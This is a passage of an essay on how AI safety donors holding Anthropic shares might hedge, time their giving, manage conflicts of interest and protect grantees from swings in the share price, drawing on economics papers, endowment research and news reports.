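Other investors may also want protection against AI, and their demand would raise the price of AI shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models ordinary households that buy AI stocks because they could lose their income in a sudden leap in AI. Chen is an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, and AI agents wrote the body of the paper from his outline. When the chance of such a leap is 1% a year, AI stocks in the model trade at 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks at 13.3 times. In a year without a leap, AI stocks would therefore return about four percentage points less than other stocks.

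Donors who buy or keep AI shares pay that price too, and it could cancel much of the three points a year that the hedge seemed to be worth for Anthropic, though the model's numbers are only illustrative. The premium is also smaller if a leap might cause extinction, since the shares would protect nobody if it did. If a leap has a 20% chance of causing extinction, the two ratios fall to 20.5 and 12.0.

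Other donors' holdings matter even more. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* gives the example of a donor whose billion dollars would be half of all philanthropic funding this year. If that billion grows tenfold in AI stocks, so do the much larger fortunes that other future donors already hold in the same stocks, and the donor's $10 billion becomes a small part of the total.

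The same thing can happen in the two-state example. If the field as a whole keeps six sevenths of its money in the share, it has more than five times as much to spend in the fast state as in the slow one. On the logarithmic curve, a dollar then does about 1.8 times as much good in the slow state, even though the underlying need is three times as great in the fast one. A small donor therefore gets about 29% more good from cash than from the share.

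Hedging would justify the field holding six sevenths of its money in AI shares only if need were more than five times greater in the fast state and the share tracked that need perfectly. With a correlation of 0.5, no difference in need would be large enough unless the share also had a higher expected return than cash. The hedging argument is therefore strongest for donors who own little AI stock in a field that also owns little, and today's safety donors are in nearly the opposite position.

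### Profiting from the danger

Many people find it wrong to make money from the thing they are trying to prevent. Roth Tran draws on the philosopher William Irvine, who rejects the principle that benefiting from someone else's wrongdoing is always wrong but takes seriously the principle that enabling it is wrong. On that view, the objection to owning AI shares depends mainly on whether owning them helps the company do more of what the donor fears.

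Holding existing shares probably has little effect on what a company does. The company gets no cash when one investor buys its stock from another, and a donor who sells passes the shares to someone else. Roth Tran found only limited evidence that such trades change companies' behavior. In one model she cites, investors who shun polluters would have to account for at least 20% of the investment in a company to make it clean up. Buying new shares can matter more because it funds the company's work. Hillebrandt warns that funding a start-up can make possible harmful work that would not otherwise have happened, and buyers in Anthropic's private rounds and its listing gave the company money to build more powerful models.

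Roth Tran's reassurance also depends on foundations being small relative to the companies they invest in. The charitable pools linked to Anthropic hold about a sixth of its shares, so their decisions to hold or sell could affect the share price and therefore the terms on which Anthropic can raise money.

The risk to donors' judgment is harder to address. Roth Tran notes that foundation staff whose salaries depend on a company's stock might put less effort into opposing that company. An AI safety grantmaker in that position could find reasons to avoid funding groups that want strict regulation, without consciously deciding to protect the stock. Anthropic seems aware of a similar problem among its employees. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reports that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero.

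Roth Tran suggests that foundations could avoid owning the company by using stock options, or other shares whose prices tend to move with the company's. That may reduce public criticism, but the grantmaker's budget would still rise and fall with the company's share price. Holding a basket of AI shares would at least remove the reason to favour one AI company over its rivals. If an outside trustee sold the shares under fixed instructions, grantmakers couldn't time sales to suit the company, though they would still know where their budget came from.

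The severity of the conflict depends on what the donor funds. Roth Tran observes that research on capturing carbon need not reduce an oil company's profits, whereas a campaign against smoking cuts tobacco sales. Research that makes AI models more reliable similarly need not reduce Anthropic's profits, and may even help it sell its models. A donor who funds a campaign to pause AI development would be trying to lower the value of the shares that pay for it.

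## The case for giving now, and the case for waiting

Donors must also decide when to make their grants. Someone who keeps AI shares for another year may have more to give, but each dollar may do less good by then, or none at all. Waiting a year beats giving today only if:

expected growth of the shares × chance the money is still useful × value of a dollar next year relative to now > 1

Suppose a donor expects Anthropic's shares to grow 80% over the next year and sees a 90% chance that safety grants can still make a difference by then. She also thinks a dollar will do half as much good in a year, because other donors will have arrived. Waiting would therefore do an expected 1.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.81 times as much good as giving now, so she should give now.

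Raising the 90% to 100% would only bring the result to 0.9, so her answer would stay the same. But waiting would be better if she expected growth of more than 122%, or if she thought a dollar next year would do at least 62% as much good as one today. The table shows how the 62% threshold changes under other assumptions.

| Expected growth of the shares | 90% chance the money is still useful | 70% chance |
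|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101% | 130% |
| 26% | 88% | 113% |
| 80% | 62% | 79% |

Multiplying averages overstates the value of waiting if a dollar does less good when the shares do well. Suppose the shares are equally likely to rise to 3.1 times their current price or fall to half of it, which is still 80% growth on average. A later dollar is worth 0.3 of today's if the shares rise, because other Anthropic donors are rich too, and 0.7 if they fall. The average is still 0.5, but the result drops from 0.81 to 0.58. If the need for safety work rises strongly enough with the shares, as mission hedgers expect, multiplying averages understates the value of waiting.

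### How fast the shares might grow

The 80% figure comes from a forecast that an adviser to safety donors published in March 2026, when Anthropic had recently sold stock at a $380 billion valuation. The adviser thought the company would be worth $600 billion if its shares traded freely, expected growth of about 80% a year from there, and guessed a valuation of $900 billion for a listing at the end of 2026.

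Anthropic did much better than that. Its November listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, two and a half times the adviser's estimate for March. Some of the increase came from new investment rather than a rise in the value of existing shares. The valuation was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

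The price has since swung widely. It fell as low as $73.85 in late November, according to *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), from the automated news digest AiSeek. On December 3 it reached a record $118.86, according to *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. That is a rise of 61% within ten days. At 70% volatility, a typical swing over eight months is about 57%, so one good run since March is weak evidence about the average return a donor should expect.

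Part of the gain since March came from the private price being too low, which public trading has probably corrected. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the broker Needham set a price target of $150 on the day trading began. Brokers' targets are usually for about a year ahead and tend to be optimistic. Needham's was 81% above the listing price but is only 26% above the December 3 price.

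Anthropic's business is growing fast enough to make large gains conceivable. Its revenue was $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). But buyers of the stock can see those figures too. Growth of 80% a year would also take the company from $1.5 trillion to $8.7 trillion in three years. A donor who accepts 26% growth instead should wait only if a dollar next year will do at least 88% as much good as one today.

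### Whether a later dollar does less good

Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, argued that a donation will do far less once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares and give. He normally gives away half his income and was considering drawing on his savings to give more before then. In his example, he has $200,000 for a charity that will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. He could give half in each year or all of it now. The $100,000 that he could give in either year would add 9% to the charity's funding this year but only 1% next year.

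On the logarithmic curve, that makes a dollar next year worth about 11% of a dollar today. If there is a 90% chance that the money will still be useful then, the shares would have to grow almost tenfold in a year to justify waiting.

Kaufman's second reason is that charities take time to grow. Suppose a group of ten people can at most double each year. A grant that takes it to 20 people now lets it grow to 40 next year, when the new donors arrive. Without the grant, it could grow only to 20 next year, however much the new donors offered.

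He has seen a large funder arrive before, and wishes he had given more to 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, before Open Philanthropy began funding it. A GiveWell post (2016) also touched on the possibility of new donors arriving. Its author was drawn to opportunities that did not suit Good Ventures, and hoped that Open Philanthropy would later meet more donors who might fund them.

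Kaufman warned that Anthropic could fail, that it could take a long time to list, or that its employees could prefer other causes. The first two worries have mostly passed. When he wrote, a prediction market put the median listing date at June 2027 and the press was discussing a $300 billion valuation. Anthropic listed seven months sooner, at five times that valuation. But most employees still can't sell, so the low-funding period he wanted to use has lasted longer than the listing date alone would suggest.

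His tenfold jump describes one charity, and evidence about whole fields suggests a smaller fall in value. GiveWell lowered its funding bar from eight times its benchmark to six, which implies that its last dollar now does about 75% as much good as before. If the same were true of AI safety, the opening example would come to 1.8 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.2, and waiting would be better. With growth of 26%, the result would be 0.85, and giving now would be better.

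Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team increased its grants from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and a member of its staff judged that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If returns were logarithmic, it would have fallen by about 70%. The most likely explanation is that the team previously had too few people to assess grants and was leaving good ones unfunded. The estimate comes from the grantmaker itself, but it suggests that later dollars can do as much good as earlier ones if the number of grantmakers grows along with the money.

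Donors may also know more later. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) gives "nearsightedness", the difficulty of seeing far ahead, as a reason to do some work later. Suppose a donor must choose between two research programmes, one of which is useless, and will find out which one in a year. A grant today has an even chance of going to the useless programme, so waiting doubles the expected value of her dollar. That would cancel the whole fall in value in the opening example and raise the result to 1.62. But she will learn which programme works only if somebody else funds both until then.

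Ord also lists reasons to start early. Fields need time to grow, and it is easier to set their direction at the beginning. His distinction suggests funding researcher training and new organisations now, and research on specific AI systems once those systems exist.

### How long the money stays useful

The prospect of advanced AI arriving soon weakens the case for waiting one year by less than it might seem, although people who expect it often treat it as a decisive reason to give now. Assuming a constant yearly chance of reaching the point where grants no longer help, a 50% chance of reaching it within five years leaves an 87% chance that money will still be useful after one year. If there is a 50% chance of reaching it within two years, the chance that money will still be useful after one year is 71%.

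Both the losses and the growth compound over longer periods. If money has a 90% chance each year of remaining useful, it has a 59% chance of still being useful after five years. If shares grow 15% a year, waiting five years is worthwhile only if a dollar given then does at least 84% as much good as one given today. If they grow 80% a year, the threshold falls to 9%. A donor who really expected 80% annual growth for five years should therefore wait, even though the one-year test favored giving now. The arrival of new donors lowers the value of a dollar mainly once, while the growth would continue every year.

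These sums treat giving as all or nothing, whereas a large funder can spend part of its money each year. On the logarithmic curve, the best share to spend each year equals the yearly chance that the money becomes useless:

| Even chance that grants stop helping within | Share of the fund to spend each year |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% |
| 5 years | 13% |
| 20 years | 3% |

If the good done grows with the logarithm of spending, the expected investment return doesn't affect what fraction of its money a funder should give now. A higher return makes each saved dollar grow more, but it also makes the funder richer later, when an extra dollar does less good, and these two effects cancel exactly.

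The same reasoning leads to patient philanthropy, the idea that a donor who cares about future people as much as present ones should invest for a long time and spend slowly. The economist Philip Trammell has modelled how such a donor should spend when returns are constant, extra spending does less and less good, and the yearly discount for risks such as extinction is low. If that discount is 0.5%, a fund that earns 5% a year should spend only 0.5% of its money annually, and would be about 80 times as large after a century. A patient donor has even more reason to wait if other donors are spending everything now. Kaufman argues for giving now because he expects other donors to spend later.

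Patient philanthropy depends on the discount staying low for decades, which is exactly what people with short AI timelines doubt. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model for AI safety in which a single funder buys research and influence over AI developers. Money it doesn't spend grows, and the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. They found these approximate spending rates for the years to 2030:

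| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

They put the field's actual spending at no more than 3% a year. The funder in the model saves when the problem is hard and time is long, until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but it can't wait when time is short. Slower growth in the field's money led to a lower spending rate, although a simple comparison of returns suggests the opposite. This is probably because a funder that expects to be rich later can afford to spend more today.

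Cook and Corlouer started with a budget of $4 billion. Increasing it to $40 billion raised their measure of success from 0.32 to 0.67. By their figures, each dollar between $6 billion and $40 billion did on average only about 22% as much good as each of the first $400 million added to the starting budget. If Anthropic's wealth causes a similar jump in funding, a dollar given later may lose far more of its value than GiveWell's new bar suggests.

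These models' results depend heavily on their assumptions. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model, which gives a best spending rate of no more than 5% a year even with an aggressive timeline, though the essay describes the model as wrong in its details. Both models also treat all safety donors as one funder, but a small donor has to account for what the others will do.

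### What interest rates imply about timelines

Financial markets offer an outside check on short timelines. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of transformative AI should raise interest rates whether it turns out well or badly. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savers, borrowers have to pay more. The standard formula is:

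real interest rate = discount rate + (preference for steady consumption × expected growth)

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation, and the discount rate includes the chance of dying. In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set the discount rate at 1% and the preference at 1. Raising expected growth from 2% to 30% then raises the real rate from 3% to 31%. The actual 30-year real rate in the US ended 2022 at 1.6%. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, donors could borrow at low rates to fund AI safety immediately, or bet that rates would rise.

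Rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He still considered it within historical norms and far below what 30% growth would require. He attributed much of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy, and thought borrowing to build data centres had probably pushed rates up too.

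Critics question whether AI would raise interest rates. The economist Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), points out that growth can bring better goods as well as more of them. If a dollar will buy much better things in the future, people may save more today, which could lower rates.

Market reactions to AI news also fit the theory poorly. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields, the interest rates investors earn on the bonds, fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. In the simplest model, that would mean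 good news about AI made investors expect slower growth in consumption, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance.

Yields may also fall if the gains from AI go to wealthy people who save most of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that falling yields need not reflect pessimism about growth, because AI could improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This would make sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but it doesn't prove that investors expect this.

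*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) extends the theory in a way that makes today's low interest rates harder to reconcile with short timelines. In its model, households compete to get rich before AI replaces human labour, because their wealth will determine how much of the AI workforce they control. This competition would push one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%.

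The level of interest rates is therefore decent evidence that most investors do not expect explosive growth soon, but weak evidence about the danger from AI, because nobody can profit from a correct bet on extinction. For the timing test, it matters most that assumptions about growth and time are consistent. If markets are right about AI, money will probably stay useful for a long time, but Anthropic's shares should also earn ordinary returns. If markets underrate AI, the shares may grow much faster, but there may be less time to use the money. A donor who expects both 80% growth and decades to spend the money needs a reason to think investors have misjudged Anthropic but not AI.

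### Whether donors who wait will give

The test assumes that the donor eventually gives the money. If she might not, the chance that she does becomes a fourth number to multiply by. With 80% growth and a later dollar worth 75% of today's, waiting scores 1.2 before this adjustment, so it is better than giving now only if the chance that she follows through is above about 82%.

There is little direct evidence on how often people keep large pledges of stock. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise at least half their wealth to charity, is not binding. It lets signers give in their wills, so it can take decades to learn whether they kept their pledges. Anthropic's co-founders can also revoke their pledges.

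In one small experiment, people donated 50% more when they decided immediately but paid a week later. Delaying payment can therefore help charities if the donor has already committed. A revocable pledge may attract an equally generous promise, but the donor can change her mind when the payment comes due.

The first stock sales by Anthropic staff are weak evidence about their plans for giving. In the spring tender offer, employees reportedly sold about $5 billion of stock for themselves, while their donor-advised funds (DAFs) sold only $250 million. But rules capped the DAF sales, and employees would have sold more through the funds if they could.

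Donors can take years to spend their money even after giving it up irrevocably. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb endowed the Navigation Fund with about $1 billion, and the fund granted $4 million in its first year and more than $60 million a year by 2025. Joining an existing fund may shorten that delay. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving now runs separate funds for causes such as AI safety and seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year.

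### Donors with cash and donors with locked shares

Kaufman's argument applies most directly to people who already have cash, because they can make grants before the new money arrives. If they hold Treasury bills paying 4% while they wait, the opening example gives 1.04 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. They could buy Anthropic shares instead, but only at the public price.

Employees whose shares are locked do not have the same choice. Dina reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, but must wait to sell most of the rest. They can decide now how much to commit and which grants to make first. They could also agree with donors who have cash that each will direct some of the other's grants.

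When the lockup ends in spring, much of the money may have to wait anyway because there are too few grantmakers. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators for $140 million of grants a year, or about $47 million each. By rough estimates, 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously assess AI safety grants. At the same rate, they could handle $1.4 billion to $2.8 billion a year. A tenth of the employees' and co-founders' pledges would be about $18 billion at the listing price. If that much went to AI safety, they would need six to 13 years to assess grants for all of it. Larger grants and new staff would shorten that, and donors with cash can pay to recruit and train those staff before spring.

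## The case for protecting grantees rather than the portfolio

Donors who want to keep their AI shares could still shield the charities they fund from a fall in the share price. Much of the harm from a volatile portfolio comes from sudden grant cuts. A charity that loses half its income has to dismiss researchers it took years to recruit, and it may not get them back when the price recovers. If the funder draws on its savings in bad years and rebuilds them in good ones, the same total funding can do more good.

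Protecting grantees works best when the share price recovers after a fall. If it never recovers, as happened with more than half of the US stocks that Mauboussin and Callahan studied, someone has to receive less money, and the funder can only choose who and when.

### Smoothing the grants budget

One way to absorb a swing is to change the budget slowly. Some university endowments, the invested funds that help pay a university's costs, use a smoothing rule like this one:

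this year's grants = 70% of last year's grants + 30% of the target

The target is a fixed percentage of the fund's current value. Gupta reported in the Yale Daily News that Yale's rule in 2015 used 80% and 20%.

A $1 billion fund that spends 8% a year makes $80 million in grants. If the fund halves in value, its grants fall to $40 million without smoothing, but only to $68 million under the smoothing rule (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40), so grantees lose 15% of this funding rather than 50%. If the share price then returns to its old level within a year, the next year's grants are again about $68 million under the rule. Without smoothing, they would jump from $40 million to $74 million.

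But $68 million is 13.6% of what the fund has left. The table shows what happens if the share price stays at half its old level and the fund earns nothing else.

| Year after the fall | Grants without smoothing | Grants with smoothing | Fund left without smoothing | Fund left with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40m | $68m | $460m | $432m |
| 2 | $37m | $58m | $423m | $374m |
| 3 | $34m | $50m | $389m | $324m |
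| 5 | $29m | $37m | $330m | $246m |
| 10 | $19m | $18m | $217m | $125m |

From the ninth year on, grantees receive less than they would have without smoothing. A second halving soon after the first would be worse, leaving the fund with $216 million and a smoothed budget of $53 million, nearly a quarter of its assets.

*Dynamic spending and portfolio decisions with a soft social norm* (2022), which studies funds such as Norway's oil fund, suggests that smoothing rules may be popular because people believe share prices tend to recover. The paper models a funder that is strongly averse to spending below a customary level. While its spending is still above that level, the funder responds to a loss by cutting spending by a larger percentage than it lost, to save for worse years. Adding smoothing to a simple spending rule in the model brought no benefit.

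A funder can limit the damage by capping grants as a share of the fund's current value. Manning & Napier's *How to Create an Endowment Spending Policy* gives the example of a fund that targets 5% but never spends less than 3% or more than 7%. The same proportions around an 8% target would put the ceiling at about 11%, and first-year grants would be $56 million instead of $68 million. Wang, Chapman and colleagues (2018) found in *Evaluating Spending Policies in a Low-Return Environment* that an approach using limits of 3% and 7% could make short-term cuts much less likely than a moving average would. But with a stock as volatile as Anthropic's, the ceiling would often limit grants just when grantees most needed protection.

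Smoothing also holds grants back in good years. If the fund doubled, the rule would raise the budget to $104 million rather than $160 million. A donor who thinks safety work is urgent may find that delay worse than the occasional cut.

A payout rule also fails to protect grantees if the funder abandons it after a loss. In *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2010) studied US doctoral universities between 1987 and 2009. Endowments generally followed their own payout rules after gains, but after losses many paid out less than their rules implied. A loss equal to 10% of a university's budget reduced the number of tenured and tenure-track staff by 2.9% that year and another 6.1% the next. The extra payout cuts came from universities whose endowment was close to its value when the current president took office, which suggests that presidents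 were protecting their own record.

*The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts* (2019), by contrast, finds that payouts at more than 700 universities responded equally to gains and losses over the same years. It is therefore unclear whether funders keep to their rules, even when they have long experience of them. Holders of unlisted shares may find it hardest to do so, since universities with more illiquid endowments tended to make larger staff cuts in downturns, according to NBER's *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (2010).

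### Setting aside money for promised grants

Grantees get firmer protection if the funder promises several years of grants and keeps the promised money in safe assets. If that money stays in shares, the promise makes the funder's own position riskier. Suppose the $1 billion fund promises $80 million a year for three years and leaves everything in shares. It then has $760 million uncommitted. If the shares halve, that drops to $260 million, a fall of 66%. If the fund had first moved the promised $240 million into cash, its uncommitted money would have fallen by 50%.

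The fund could instead buy government bonds that mature when each payment is due. At an interest rate of 4%, bonds to cover three yearly payments of $80 million, the first due in a year, would cost about $222 million today. The other $778 million would stay in shares. The table shows what the fund could spend from the fourth year, at 8% of its value, if the share price changes once and then stays the same.

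| What the fund does with the other $778 million | Shares halve | Shares double |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it in shares | $31m a year | $124m a year |
| Sells the shares and earns 4% | $70m a year | $70m a year |

The bonds protect the first three years of grants in every case. After a lasting fall in the shares, grantees have three years' warning of a cut from $80 million to $31 million. That is enough time to find other funders or shrink in an orderly way, but it may be too short to wait for a recovery, which has often taken even the best-performing stocks more than four years. If the shares earn 10 percentage points a year more than the bonds, this protection costs the fund about $22 million in expected returns in the first year, and less as it pays out the money.

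Dybvig (1998), in *Using Asset Allocation to Protect Spending*, turned this idea into a general strategy for endowments:

amount in risky assets = K × (fund − cost of guaranteeing current spending)

The funder chooses K. If K is 1, everything beyond the guaranteed part goes into risky assets. When prices fall, the fund leaves the guaranteed part alone, and when they rise far enough, it raises spending and moves more money into safe assets. The strategy requires a low starting budget. If safe assets earn 3% after inflation, a $1 billion fund can guarantee at most $30 million a year forever, and only if it owns no shares. A funder worried about the next decade doesn't need a perpetual guarantee. Dybvig also describes committing money for a fixed number of years and extending the commitment only when the fund can afford to.

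A funder could go further and pay all three years up front. The grantee then doesn't depend on the funder keeping its word, although a court may order the grantee to return the money if the donor goes bankrupt. But the funder needs $240 million in cash immediately, which many Anthropic employees can't raise during the lockup. Both prepaying and buying bonds usually mean selling shares. In this example the funder sells almost a quarter of its holding, so it has already partly diversified, as advised, and the remaining dispute is over whether to sell the other three quarters.

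Grants fixed in shares rather than dollars instead pass the whole change in share price to the grantee. In 2006 Warren Buffett earmarked 10 million shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, for the Gates Foundation. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Contribution to History* reports that he would give 5% of them that year and 5% of the remainder each following year. The share price therefore had to rise about 5.3% a year to keep the gifts level in dollars. A very large foundation can absorb such changes, but a small research group would struggle. A yearly grant of 12,000 Anthropic shares was worth $996,000 at the listing price, $886,000 at the low in late November and $1.43 million on December 3.

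Promising grantees fixed dollar amounts shifts the risk to charities that haven't yet received such promises. Council on Foundations' *Multi-Year Grants* gives the example of a foundation that spends $500,000 a year and has promised $200,000 of it to a food bank. When the budget falls 30% to $350,000, the food bank still gets its $200,000, and the money for everyone else drops by half, from $300,000 to $150,000. In AI safety, these cuts would often fall on new organisations, including any formed in response to recent changes in AI.

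### When a promise binds the funder

In the United States, a charity asking a court to enforce a donor's promise usually has to show that the donor promised the money, rather than merely stating an intention to give it, and that the charity relied on the promise. Seth Perlman, a lawyer quoted in The NonProfit Times' *Enforcing Pledges When Donors Change Their Minds*, gives the example of a donor who promises $100 million towards a $250 million building and withdraws after construction has begun. A safety charity might point to researchers it had hired or computing power it had agreed to rent as evidence that it relied on a promise.

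Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of US contract law, charitable promises can be binding without proof of reliance. Abely (2022), in *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions*, found that only courts in New Jersey and Iowa seemed to have adopted that rule without qualification. Perlman says New York doesn't require proof of reliance either, and courts there have long found other grounds for enforcing pledges. Judges generally want to support charitable giving and have often accepted very thin evidence of reliance.

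A signed, unconditional grant agreement gives a charity a fairly strong claim. The Council on Foundations advises that a foundation whose assets have fallen often can't cancel a multi-year grant unless the grantee agrees. Open Philanthropy honoured its existing commitments when its assets fell in 2022. By contrast, the Anthropic co-founders' pledges are revocable, and a charity that hired staff in the hope of receiving the money would probably have no claim.

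Who makes the promise also matters. According to the Council on Foundations' *Honoring Grant Commitments amid Difficult Corporate Finances*, a private foundation may not pay a legally binding pledge made by a "disqualified person", a category that includes its major donors. If an Anthropic engineer wants her foundation to pay for a three-year grant, the foundation, rather than the engineer, should sign the agreement.

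Even a strong claim may not bring in money quickly. Duke University sought the unpaid part of an $18.75 million pledge from the estate of the businessman Aubrey McClendon, then withdrew its claim. In 2015 the Pearson family's foundation agreed to give the University of Chicago $100 million in nine yearly instalments for an institute on global conflicts. They were in court by 2018, and in 2023 the judge was still deciding which claims could go ahead (Broomes, 2023, *Pearson Family Members Foundation v. University of Chicago*). If a funder's shares have become almost worthless, the funder may still be unable to pay after a court confirms the debt.

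The Pearson agreement contained one clause that safety funders could copy. If the university missed certain obligations, the donors could suspend an instalment while it fixed the problem, but they still had to cover the institute's running costs up to a limit. For the $13 million instalment due in 2018, that limit was $1.3 million. A similar clause could let a funder delay money for expansion after a market fall while it kept paying for existing staff.

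Such clauses affect both sides' accounts. FEI Daily's *Financial Reporting and Regulatory Update* explains that under the US standard, a grant is conditional only if the grantee must overcome a barrier, such as a measurable performance target, and the funder can keep or recover the money if the grantee fails to do so. If a funder unconditionally promises $1 million a year for three years, the charity records roughly $3 million of income at once and the funder records the same amount as an expense. KPMG's *FASB clarifies how NFPs and others account for grants* notes that both entries come later if the promise is conditional.

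An unconditional promise therefore makes a charity look financially stronger, which can help it attract other donors or borrow. It can also mislead a board that reads the accounts carelessly, because a charity with $3 million of recorded income may have only $1 million in the bank. A clause that let the funder stop paying if Anthropic's stock fell below a set price would probably make the grant conditional, and it would leave the grantee unprotected against that fall.

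### Reserves, exit grants and emergency funds

Cash that a grantee already holds protects the grantee even if the funder breaks its promise. The usual measure of this protection is runway, the number of months the grantee can operate on that cash. A grantee that spends $6 million a year and has $3 million in the bank has a runway of six months.

The best evidence on how charities use large flexible gifts comes from the giving of the writer MacKenzie Scott, who has given more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organisations. Recipients may spend the money on anything, at any time. *Breaking the Mold*, a study for the Center for Effective Philanthropy by Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025), draws on a survey of 813 recipients and a comparison of recipients' tax filings with those of similar nonprofits. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget in the previous year.

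Most recipients spent the gift slowly. By mid-2024, those that received it in 2020 had spent a median of 60%, and only 15% of all recipients had spent everything. Two years after the gift, the median recipient's reserves would cover twice as many months of expenses as those of comparable nonprofits. Much of that difference comes from the size of the gift, since 77% of a year's budget covers about nine months of costs. The more useful finding is that charities saved much of the money without being required to.

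About 81% of recipients said they had no challenges in receiving or using the gift, and half said it had made fundraising easier. Only 7% expected a lot of difficulty covering the continuing costs of what they had started, though another 21% expected some.

These results may overstate the benefits of large gifts. Scott looked for organisations with stable finances and experienced leaders, so her recipients might have done better than similar nonprofits even without the gifts. Fewer than half of those invited answered the survey, and people who have received millions of dollars have reason to describe the gifts favourably. The Center received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study. Many AI safety charities are also much younger than the typical recipient, which had 50 staff and a budget of $7 million.

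Growth also shortens runway. The median recipient's expenses rose by nearly 50% in two years, so the same reserve covered fewer months. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes an AI safety research group planning to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. If its costs rose in proportion, a fixed reserve would cover half as many months by the end of that year. A funder that sets a reserve target should therefore base it on next year's budget. Meeting such targets across the whole field would be expensive. If safety charities together spent $400 million a year, giving them all six more months of runway would take $200 million out of current work.

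Funders can also make a final grant to ease the end of their support. In 2019 GiveWell recommended $170,000 to fund a research assistant at the University of California, Berkeley, for two years. GiveWell didn't plan to renew the grant, so it recommended a final $88,000, enough for one more year with a small adjustment for living costs, according to its *UC Berkeley — Research Support Exit Grant*. Open Philanthropy's *Charity Science Health — Exit Grant* records a grant of $214,425 to cover the charity's operating costs until May 2020 while it looked for other funders.

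Exit grants cost a funder little when it drops one charity, but a lot when its assets crash and it has to drop many. If a funder has to cut $40 million from an $80 million budget and gives every departing grantee six months' funding, it saves only $20 million in the first year. It has to find the other $20 million when its shares are cheapest, unless it set the money aside beforehand.

A pooled emergency fund needs less cash than separate reserves if charities run into trouble at different times. Suppose ten charities each have a 10% chance of losing $1 million of income in a given year. If the losses are independent, a $2 million pool covers all of them in 93% of years. If all ten charities depend on Anthropic's share price, they lose the income in the same year, and the pool covers a fifth of the $10 million they need. An emergency fund for AI safety would therefore have to be large and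 hold no AI stocks. The fund might also encourage charities to save less, so it could require each member to keep a minimum runway.

The field already has funders that can act quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes a multi-donor fund, founded in 2023 by the former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang, that aims to fill time-sensitive gaps. In a general slump, the fund's usefulness as a backstop would depend on how much cash it held and what assets its donors owned.

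### What the protection costs

Long commitments can leave money with projects that turn out badly. If a funder prepays three years of grants at $80 million a year and learns after the first year that a quarter of them are not worth continuing, it can no longer redirect $40 million, a sixth of the total. AI changes quickly, so even a well-run project may become obsolete within three years.

GiveWell's experience with Dispensers for Safe Water, a programme that helps people in Africa treat their drinking water, shows the value of being able to stop funding. GiveWell decided not to renew its grant after new data showed that fewer people used the dispensers than expected. GiveWell's *Following the data on Dispensers for Safe Water* describes a 24-month transition in which the charity that runs the programme is handing over operations to governments where it can. A funder can protect grantees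 and still end funding gradually like this, but GiveWell would not have had that choice if it had paid for ten years in advance.

Funders can keep some control by making later payments depend on the grantee's work rather than the funder's wealth. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms & Conditions*, for example, makes payments subject to the grantee's compliance with the agreement. Such terms bring back some of the uncertainty that a long grant is meant to remove, and they suit research poorly when nobody can say in advance what a good result would look like.

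Some funders worry that a charity with plenty of cash will stop trying. Scott's recipients offer little support for this, but they judged their own success. Fewer than 1% called their new or expanded programmes unsuccessful, a rate too low to be reliable. About 70% did collect information on the effects of their work. A funder could ask for that information every year without threatening to take the money back, and use it to decide on the next grant.

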